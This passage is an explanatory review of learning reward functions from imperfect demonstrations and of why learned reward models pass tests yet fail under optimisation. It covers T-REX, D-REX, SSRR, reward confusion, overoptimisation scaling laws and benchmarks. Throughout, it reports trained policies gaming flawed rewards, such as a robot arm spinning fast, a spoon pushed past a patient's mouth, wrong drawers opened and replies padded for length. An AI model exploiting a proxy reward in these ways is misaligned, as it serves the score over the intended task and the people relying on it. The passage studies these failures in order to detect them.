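A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward was accurate, so Brown and colleagues also drew extrapolation plots. Each point is one recorded run, with its true score on the horizontal axis and its total learned reward, rescaled to the same range, on the vertical axis. The plots include the demonstrations and other runs that scored much higher. If the learned reward extrapolates well, the points keep rising along the same line beyond the best demonstration.

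They did so in five of the eight games. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. The fit was also poor in Q\*bert, yet the T-REX player scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had learned to score repeatedly by getting an enemy called Coily to jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. The higher score is weak evidence that the reward model had captured what the players were trying to do.

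These plots are an easier test of the learned reward than optimisation is. In their follow-up work, Brown and colleagues took the extra runs from agents they had trained for longer on the true score. An optimiser searches for behaviour that the learned reward overrates, but these runs are unlikely to include it because agents trained this way tend to play well.

### When is an improvement guaranteed?

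The follow-up paper is also the source of the guarantee that didn't cover the robot's dial, under which a policy is certain to beat the average demonstration. In tasks with many steps, errors can accumulate, and the condition is

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

J is the total true reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. ε is the learned reward's largest error in any situation. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features. ε_Φ is the largest difference between the trained policy and the best policy in how often any one feature occurs, again counting later steps less.

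The proof compares the trained policy with the best one. Because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the two policies' learned rewards differ by at most ε_Φ. At each step, the learned reward may also be too low by up to ε for the best policy and too high by up to ε for the trained one. Over all the discounted steps, these errors add up to at most 2ε / (1 − γ). The trained policy beats the demonstrations if it falls short of the best policy by less than they do.

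Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so no total can exceed 10. The best policy earns 8 and the demonstrations average 5, a margin of 3. With ε = 0.1 and ε_Φ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the learned policy is certain to earn at least 5.5. It is not guaranteed to beat a demonstration that earned 7. If ε were 0.15, the right-hand side would rise to 3.5, which exceeds the margin, and the learned policy would no longer be guaranteed to beat even the demonstrations' average.

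With rewards between 0 and 1, no demonstrator is bad enough to meet the condition once the largest error reaches 0.5. The condition is easiest to meet when demonstrators perform far below the best possible level, which favours experiments with weak demonstrations. *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (Huo, Wang and Xu, 2023) derives a condition that doesn't require a weighted sum of features. But its margin contains the factor 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so improvement can be much harder to guarantee on long tasks.

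Rankings help by ruling out wrong rewards. Brown and colleagues show that if each comparison eliminated a random half of the remaining candidates, seven comparisons would eliminate over 99% of them. But real comparisons overlap in which candidates they eliminate. If the candidates for the robot's dial are straight lines, the first of the ten pairs eliminates every line that slopes downwards, and the other nine eliminate no more.

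### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX, the method in the follow-up paper, needs no human rankings. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then replaces a growing share of that policy's actions with random ones. In the Atari tests, the share ranged from 2% to 100%. The method ranks the resulting runs on the assumption that more noise means worse play, and gives them to T-REX. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Pong it scored −9.5, against 14 for the best demonstration.

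Some of these gains may have had little to do with the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues trained another player with a reward of 1 for every time step, which encourages only keeping the game going. It beat the best demonstration in three of the seven Atari games, including Q\*bert, where it scored 17,074 against the demonstration's 850. D-REX did better than this player in every game but Pong. The constant reward was useless in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can prolong the game by doing nothing. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) similarly acknowledges that the results of its method, which rewards exploration, depend partly on tasks in which seeking novelty happens to earn a high true reward.

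D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove that with three runs, D-REX's loss pushes the middle run's reward to the midpoint of the other two. If the other two had 0% and 100% noise, a middle run with 1% noise would get the same reward as one with 50%. When Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained agents in ten games and robot tasks, performance instead followed an S-shaped curve. Fitted curves of this shape had an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.81 under D-REX's assumption.

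Their correction, SSRR, starts with a rough reward and a policy, both learned from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-curve to those scores. It then trains a new reward model to match the curve. On three simulated robots, the new reward's correlation with the true reward was between 0.94 and 0.97, while D-REX's ranged from −0.02 to 0.85. On one of the robots, Ant, the best demonstration earned 1,202, compared with 2,185 for D-REX and 3,944 for SSRR.

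SSRR also improved on human demonstrations with a real robot. A person guided a robot arm through five topspin table-tennis strokes, which the researchers describe as suboptimal. The trained robot returned the ball 32% faster, but the comparison left out the quarter of its strokes that failed.

Every run that these methods create is a degraded copy of the demonstrated behaviour, so the rankings contain no examples of better behaviour. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), by SSRR's inventors, adds that the effect of noise depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and that noise doesn't produce every kind of bad performance.

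Huo and colleagues refined D-REX by giving more weight to pairs with similar noise levels, then tested the learned rewards above the demonstrated range, using runs by a better-trained agent.

| Simulated robot | Correlation with true reward, noisy runs used in training | Correlation, better unseen runs | Copying policy's true reward | Trained policy's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.91 | 0.90 | 393 | 1,107 |
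| Hopper | 0.99 | −0.62 | 973 | 2,809 |
| Walker2d | 0.95 | −0.12 | 233 | 1,826 |
| Ant | 0.95 | 0.96 | 697 | 613 |

For Hopper, the learned reward fit the training runs almost perfectly, but the correlation was negative on the better runs. Optimising that reward still produced a policy that scored almost three times as high as plain copying. For Ant, the reward extrapolated almost perfectly by this measure, but the trained policy did worse than plain copying. This may be because a reward needs to be accurate for the behaviour that arises during optimisation, which may look quite different from another agent's good runs. Whatever the reason, a good extrapolation plot is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better policy. The same is true of high accuracy on familiar data, which a reward can have and still fail badly under optimisation.

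### Shortcuts between familiar states

Li and colleagues cut a robot's pick-and-place time from 100 seconds to 12 with a method that assumes demonstrators reach the right goal by a slow route. The method learns to score each demonstrated state by how close it is to the goal, measured in demonstrated steps, and rewards the robot for getting closer. An earlier version of this idea pushed the score of every state outside the demonstrations towards zero, which discouraged shortcuts.

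Li and colleagues instead fill in the missing values from the robot's own attempts. Suppose the robot leaves a state that is 20 steps from the goal and, four moves later, reaches one that is 10 steps away. If the model's estimates for both states look reliable, the method assigns the three states in between distances of 17.5, 15 and 12.5 steps. Each move on the shortcut counts as 2.5 demonstrated steps of progress and earns a correspondingly larger reward.

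In one test, a demonstrator who couldn't move diagonally crossed a grid along its top row and then down its right-hand side. The trained agent could move diagonally, but only this method, of the seven compared, found the diagonal route. SSRR, which assumes noisy demonstrations rather than restricted ones, failed to learn a successful policy when the researchers limited how far the demonstrator could move a simulated arm at each step.

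The method avoids much of the risk of extrapolation because the demonstrations include the goal, where the reward is highest, and only the route is new. It therefore doesn't apply to tasks without a clear end point, such as choosing the best speed on the dial. Measuring only progress can also miss harm along the way. If an arm knocks over a glass while moving between two familiar positions, it still receives the interpolated reward for progress.

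### Demonstrators who each know one part

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study when imperfect demonstrations contain enough information to recover the right reward. They start with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and keep every reward consistent with all of these limits, rather than first choosing the reward that fits best. In the dial example, suppose the engineers know that speed 4 earns at most 1 less than the best speed. This rules out the line 2 + 6x, under which speed 4 would earn 36 less than speed 10.

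Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that this set approaches the right set if some weighted mix of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the declared limits are small. It can also approach the right set when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward would make at least one demonstrator look worse than that demonstrator's limit allows. They also construct cases in which ranking methods like T-REX keep a fixed error even though the demonstrations could identify the right rewards almost exactly.

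The first test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The error was how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.39 to 0.04. With a standard method that fits a single reward to all the data, it barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools that a language model could use. With all five demonstrators, the learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator.

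The weak point is the declared limit on how much better than the demonstrator anything could be, because that is usually what engineers want to find out. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings to tune.

In November 2026, Pan, Lu and colleagues proposed in *Imitating the Imperfect* that each demonstrator's skill be estimated from the data, with a few expert labels to identify which behaviour is good. Their method also updates the reward model on the policy's own runs throughout training. In simulated control tasks, it performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal demonstrations, even when each demonstrator behaved optimally just 5% to 15% of the time.

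In both papers' experiments, the data already contained the best behaviour, spread across different people or different moments. The trained system can outperform each demonstrator by combining the best parts, but the experiments don't test whether a learned reward is still reliable for behaviour that none of the demonstrators knew.

### How do the scores compare with good human play?

The Atari demonstrations for T-REX and D-REX came mainly from agents whose training the researchers had deliberately cut short. The researchers also used true scores for more than the final evaluation. In the main T-REX experiment, they ranked the demonstrations by true score. Both papers report the best of three training runs, as judged by the true score. Chen and colleagues trained five reward models for each robot and optimised the one that correlated best with the true reward. An engineer without a true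 score couldn't make any of these choices.

Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with DQfD+A, an earlier method that learned from recordings of a much stronger human player. Of the seven games in both sets of results, T-REX beat that player's best score only in Breakout, by 221 to 79. It reached about a third of the player's score in Q\*bert and less than 1% in Seaquest, where the player scored 101,120.

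DQfD+A beat its best demonstration in three of nine games, including Enduro, where it scored 1,200 points against 803. This comes closer to testing a learned reward at the upper end of human skill. But DQfD+A also received 3,400 additional judgements based on the true score during training, so its reward model didn't have to extrapolate from the demonstrations alone.

Claims of superhuman play on Atari often rest on a human baseline that represents a beginner, as *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out. On a scale where random play scores 0% and this baseline scores 100%, the median human world record is about 4,400%. Agents trained on the true score can beat some of these records, and the best agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) broke 24 across 57 games. None of the learned rewards described here has been shown to produce play at that level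 from demonstrations alone.

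## Why can a reward model pass its tests and still reward bad behaviour?

Learned rewards for Atari games often stayed accurate for play that no demonstration contained. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied tasks where learned rewards did not stay accurate, even though the reward models had passed the usual test. In these tasks, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target (Reacher), feeds a patient with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded 324 attempts, replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. They paired every attempt with every other and used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs without mistakes. Reward models trained on these pairs picked the better attempt in 93% to 98%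 of 1,770 new pairs.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned reward of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45 and 3 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 17 and 10 |

The last column shows that the learned reward was higher for the worse policy in every task, so weak training doesn't explain the failures and a better optimiser wouldn't have helped. More data of the same kind didn't reliably help either. In Reacher, increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised held-out accuracy from 94% to 97% and success from 4% to 10%, but the policy's true reward fell from −13 to −43.

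The recordings included the expert's attempts, so the data already contained excellent behaviour. The optimiser still chose behaviour outside the data, because the learned reward was higher there. This doesn't happen in every task. With the largest dataset for HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, the learned reward correctly gave the better policy a higher score. Tien and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's simple true reward. It depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly.

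### A curve that continues the wrong way

In most of the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. If x is the spoon's position in centimetres on a line from front to back, with the mouth at 0, then x is negative in front of the face and rises as the spoon moves closer. The true reward for closeness is −|x|, but the model learned something more like x.

| Spoon position | True reward for closeness | Learned reward |
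|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | 10 |

The two functions agree wherever there are many recordings, so test pairs from the same source show almost no difference between them. But the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the trained robot moved it towards the back of the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs from the model would not have fixed this error, because the spoon's position does matter to the patient.

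### A feature that merely accompanies reward

In Reacher, the true reward depends on how far the fingertip is from the target and how much force the joints use. The reward model also received the joint angles, the joint speeds, and the target's coordinates. Tien and colleagues call such irrelevant inputs distractors. The recordings happened to contain slightly more states with both high speed and high reward, so the model learned a small positive weight for speed.

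A small weight on speed does little harm while speeds are low. If the model adds 0.1 for each unit of speed, speeds of up to 5 in the recordings change the score by at most 0.5, which rarely affects a ranking. An arm spinning at 200 units would gain 20. The trained policy exploited the weight on speed by folding the arm and spinning it very fast. Yet in the test recordings, the same reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target.

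Reacher policies got worse almost in proportion to the number of distractors, and removing all of them improved performance greatly. Tien and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence between the states and actions in the recordings and those of the trained policy, summed over both directions. For itch scratching, it was 18.7 with distractors and 8.6 without. But for feeding, it was 4.7 with distractors and 7.0 without, which fits the different cause of the feeding failure.

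Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to study the same problem. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If every good recording ends with the agent standing at the goal, calm water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward it. The agent can then earn that reward by stopping anywhere. With the standard method, the reward model learned the real goal in some of the five training runs and the shortcut in others, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

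### Information the model lacks or ignores

A reward model can't score anything missing from its input. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the feeding reward model's input, the resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4% of attempts. With that information included, success was 97%. A policy without this information in its own input, but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so the omission ruined the learned reward even though the task was still easy. The KL divergence from the recordings was 45.7 without the food information and 4.7 with it.

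Sometimes the input contains the information needed to judge the behaviour, but the reward model makes little use of it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Robometer, which scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. Training against Robometer raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2.

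Robometer had passed an accuracy test on the starting policy's attempts, in which a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. This average hid poor accuracy on attempts where the robot opened the wrong drawer. A success scored higher than one of these failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. But they made up only about 17% of the failures. In the rest, the robot mostly achieved little, and a success scored higher about 91% of the time, which brought the overall figure to 0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% ≈ 85%.

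KL-penalised training can make successes and wrong-drawer failures more common at the same time. The ideal policy under the penalty multiplies each behaviour's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the behaviour's learned reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5, the policy would change as follows.

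| Outcome | Share before | Multiplier, e^(r/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 1.4 | 47% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though successes score higher, because both replace attempts that score much lower. The same problem appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer rate was 8% for the starting policy, 24% after training against Robometer, and 10% after training on task completion.

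### Choosing the luckiest score

Random errors can mislead an optimiser even when the model has no systematic fault. Suppose n options are equally good, and each score equals the true value plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the best-scoring option is the one with the largest error. The expected value of that error is

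∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that an error is below x. The integral is about 1.5 for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't pick its cases for their high scores, so it would find no bias at all.

Selection can still find a good option if the options differ in true value, but the score tends to overstate how good that option is. When the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 100 options has an average score of 3.5, half of it true value and half error.

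Picking the highest-scoring option does more harm when the reward model's errors are larger for unfamiliar behaviour, as is likely far from the training data. Suppose 100 familiar options each have a true value of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while 100 unfamiliar options each have a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, the best familiar score averages about 2.3 and the best unfamiliar score about 5.0, so the optimiser will usually choose an option with a true value of 0. In practice, similar behaviours share errors, so a thousand near-identical replies provide fewer than a thousand independent chances of a high score by luck.

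The remedies also differ. Asking more people about the same behaviours reduces random error, but it can't show what happens behind the patient's head or whether a spinning arm is useful.

### Does low error guarantee a good policy?

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) studied the problem mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's error as its average difference from the true reward over the training distribution, divided by the true reward's range. A policy's regret measures its shortfall, from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

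Their first result is reassuring. If the data give every possible action in every situation some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. For a single choice, it is enough that

ε < p × L / √2

where p is the probability of the rarest option in the data. But with 10,000 equally common replies and a regret limit of 0.1, the error must be below about 0.000007. Real chatbots have vastly more possible replies, and many are far rarer than that. The researchers prove that nobody can loosen the bound by more than a factor of √2.

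However small the allowed error, a reward model can stay within it and still let a bad policy score well. Suppose less than 1% of the robot's training data came from full speed, where its true reward is 0. A reward model could be perfect at every other speed and assign full speed a reward of 25, the same as the best speed. Its average error would be under 1%, yet an optimiser could choose full speed and have a regret of 1.

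Collecting different data might not remove every gap in coverage. If 100 bad policies have behaviours that never overlap, at least one gets no more than 1% of the data, however the engineers distribute it. Fluri and colleagues suggest that chatbots have this problem because a harmful answer can be written in countless styles. Their example is an answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could overrate that style with almost no increase in its training error.

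Even with a KL penalty, training on a reward model that passes its tests can produce bad behaviour. A similar proof covers penalised training on human comparisons, provided that each prompt has some bad reply to which the starting policy gives a low enough probability. The penalty discourages replies that the starting policy was unlikely to give, but a large enough error in the learned reward can outweigh it.

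The theorem is a worst-case result, as the researchers acknowledge. A single badly wrong reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model. Neural networks often do better than the worst case in theory. The robot-arm experiments show that ordinary training can produce such models, but Tien and colleagues looked for tasks with this failure, so we can't tell from their results how common it is. The theorem shows only that a low test error isn't enough to establish that a reward model is safe to optimise.

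### Which tests would reveal the fault?

One option is to train the reward model on lower-ranked behaviour and test it on the best. Ecologists separate their cross-validation folds in space for the same reason. This test would have exposed the fault in the learned reward for the simulated hopping robot, which was accurate on the training runs but not on better ones. But it can only find faults that appear at or below the performance of the best demonstration. For the robot's dial, a model trained on rankings of speeds 0 to 3 would pass, because it would correctly predict that 4 beats 3. In the feeding task, holding out the best attempts would still leave almost no test cases behind the head.

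When engineers suspect a particular shortcut, they can test for it by breaking the correlation it relies on. In another of the grid worlds, an agent has to pick up a key. During training, most keys are yellow and most of the distracting objects are another colour. In the test, each is equally likely to be any colour, so a reward for picking up yellow things can be distinguished from a reward for picking up keys. This method can only test for shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

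Luo and colleagues propose using the multiplier formula to check the starting policy. An engineer runs the policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the average rewards. If wrong-object failures earn a higher average reward than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they made it before training in seven. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement that the check flagged, and fell from 18% to zero in two unflagged arrangements.

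The check needs labels for 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. A person can supply the labels by watching videos. However, training can create behaviour that the starting policy never shows, such as a fast spin, and the check can't score behaviour that is absent from its sample.

The most direct test is to label samples from the policy as it trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a small language model on questions with known answers, using 25,600 of the model's own answers per run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so on average it never overstated the policy's accuracy. A random right answer scored higher than a random wrong one about 96% of the time. The known answers made labelling easy, but for open-ended tasks people would have to judge the samples, and they may not be able to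 judge behaviour that surpasses their own.

Finding the fault doesn't guarantee a fix. Tien and colleagues also tried updating the training data with comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour, using 10 new attempts in each of 50 rounds. In this test, which they call preliminary, the reward models still had very low test error and the policies still performed poorly. They also tried penalising the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, with a separate network estimating the penalty, but the policy exploited that network's errors too.

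Researchers who know the true reward can compare it with the learned one without training a policy. EPIC, a metric from 2020, first removes potential-based shaping, which adds bonuses for entering a situation and matching penalties for leaving it. Because these cancel, they can't change which policy is best. EPIC then calculates √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of behaviour. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward doesn't change the result. Perfect agreement gives 0, no correlation gives 0.71 and perfect disagreement gives 1.

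A reward model's test result can depend on which behaviour it is tested on. For the robot's dial, the distance between the fitted line and the true reward is about 0.10 over speeds 0 to 4, but 0.71 over speeds 0 to 10, because the true reward rises and falls symmetrically while the line only rises. Tien and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared two reward networks. An engineer who used only the recordings would have wrongly chosen the larger network, which was closer to the true reward on the recordings (a distance of 0.21, against 0.23 for the smaller one) but further from it on behaviour from policy training (0.71 against 0.60).

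Later metrics such as DARD, which accounts for how actions change the situation, still need the true reward. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by constructing a series of policies that improve step by step from the rejected behaviour to the preferred one, then checking whether the learned reward ranks them in that order. The method assumes that the preferred behaviour is optimal, so it can't test rewards beyond the demonstrator. In the dial example, the faulty line would get a perfect score if the series ended at speed 4.

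### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Chatbot engineers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, which measures how often the model picks the better of several prepared replies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a benchmark designed to predict results after training, and reported a correlation of 0.77 with those results. It also suggested that a reward model's worst performance may be more informative than its average, which makes sense if training exploits the reward model's weak spots.

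*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly written by people and new to such benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling, where a language model writes 16 replies and the reward model chooses one. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train a policy that averaged 54.1 on other tasks before training.

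| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built from the policy's model family, with matching prompts | 50 to 69 | 48 to 54 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 weak ones of the same kind | 6 to 42 | 21 to 50 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 2 from the same family, with different prompts | 66 to 67 | 49 to 50 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 built from another model | 69 to 73 | 55 to 56 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

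The benchmark identified very poor reward models, but above a score of about 50 it barely predicted which of the nine matched models would train the best policy. The reward model with the highest score overall improved the policy by only 0.4 points, although it was the best at choosing among 16 replies. Best-of-16 sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model only has to judge replies that the starting policy already writes, whereas training changes the replies it has to judge. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, and advise engineers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

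Two reward models with nearly identical test scores can also have opposite effects on the policies they train. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which both write an explanation before choosing a reply. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. With each as the reward model for training the same policy, the reward rose steadily, but the policy's actual quality kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

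The researchers looked for differences in the models' explanations. In one example, a user describes a disastrous presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its explanation cites the reply's bulleted list. Across the three benchmarks, RRM-32B gave a wrong reason for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained with a reward model that favours lists can learn to write lists without learning to respond sympathetically. But a written explanation may not reflect the real cause of a choice. Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the reference explanations and graded the answers against them, and it ranked best in the comparison, as one would expect if its grading favoured its own reasoning.

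A policy can also exploit length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, was a useful guide overall, but that a reward model with a higher score didn't always produce a better policy. A policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer replies. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, reply length stayed much more stable and the policy did better on a test of chat quality.

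Benchmarks predict policy performance even less well when the right answer depends on the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with the ranking of the policies they trained, and found a correlation of 0.37, against 0.03 and 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks. All three figures are consistent with rankings of only six models, in which case much of the difference could be chance.

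Robot reward models can score poorly even on benchmarks. *Position* (2026), which argues that these models need more data on bad behaviour, tested how often several of them ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models scored in the low-to-mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and between 52% and 62% for using tools. They also gave high rewards to poor attempts. Training on examples of failure would teach them what to penalise, but only for the kinds of failure that someone has recorded.

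## How far can a learned reward be optimised before real quality falls?

Benchmark scores poorly predict how far a reward model can be optimised before real quality falls, so researchers also measure this directly. They train a policy against the reward model and regularly score the policy with a second measure that they trust more. In many of these experiments, both scores rise at first, then the trusted score falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The turning point varies a lot between experiments, and some runs ended before any decline appeared.

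### A large model in place of people

Asking people to judge a policy at dozens of points during training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

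They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks one of n answers. The researchers measured how far each had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The gold scores followed two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

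Scores are measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with 0 set at the starting policy's average. The score improves faster when a is larger and starts to decline earlier when b is larger. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method.

If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which takes about 147 samples.

| Samples, n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
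|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Stopping at the wrong point costs little here. Ten samples achieve 83% of the possible gain, and 1,000 samples lose only 5% of it.

With reinforcement learning, misjudging b can do much more harm, because the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at about 20. An engineer who underestimated b as 0.2 would expect it at about 55, where the gold score has in fact fallen back to zero.

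Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's choices as the gold standard. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted those results about as well, so any prediction of the later decline depends on which formula is used.

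### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. In the example, reducing b from 0.25 to 0.2 would move the best-of-n peak from 147 samples to about 1,400 and raise the peak gold score from 1 to 1.25.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many different comparisons did.

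Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a simple formula for the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. They had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels, and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that each reward model reached grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The formula's R² was between 0.97 and 0.99 with error-free labels, and between 0.95 and 0.96 when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

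If the achievable gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, which would imply a 97% increase.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit has two parts because two things restrict the policy. A policy that stays close to the starting policy can't be very selective, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which only a fraction p suit the prompt. Once K reaches about log(pM), moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. Doubling the data therefore increases the useful KL divergence by only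 log 2, or about 0.7.

The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside the data. This assumption rules out successful extrapolation. In the experiments, however, the reward models did better than random choice on entirely new prompts and answers. They must have generalised, and the theory doesn't explain why their gains followed the same curve.

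### Distance from the start and distance from the data

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different kinds of optimisation. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling before the gold score improved, and also before it fell. A large change to a policy can affect quality much less than a small one.

The KL divergence between a chatbot before and after training is a poor measure of how much the quality of its replies has changed. Suppose the chatbot opens its replies with one of 1,000 equally likely greetings, and training makes it always use the same one. The divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9, which is more than best-of-1,000 sampling produces, yet the answers are no better or worse. If training instead raises the probability of a dangerous reply from 1% to 10% and leaves the proportions of the other replies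 unchanged, the divergence is only 0.14.

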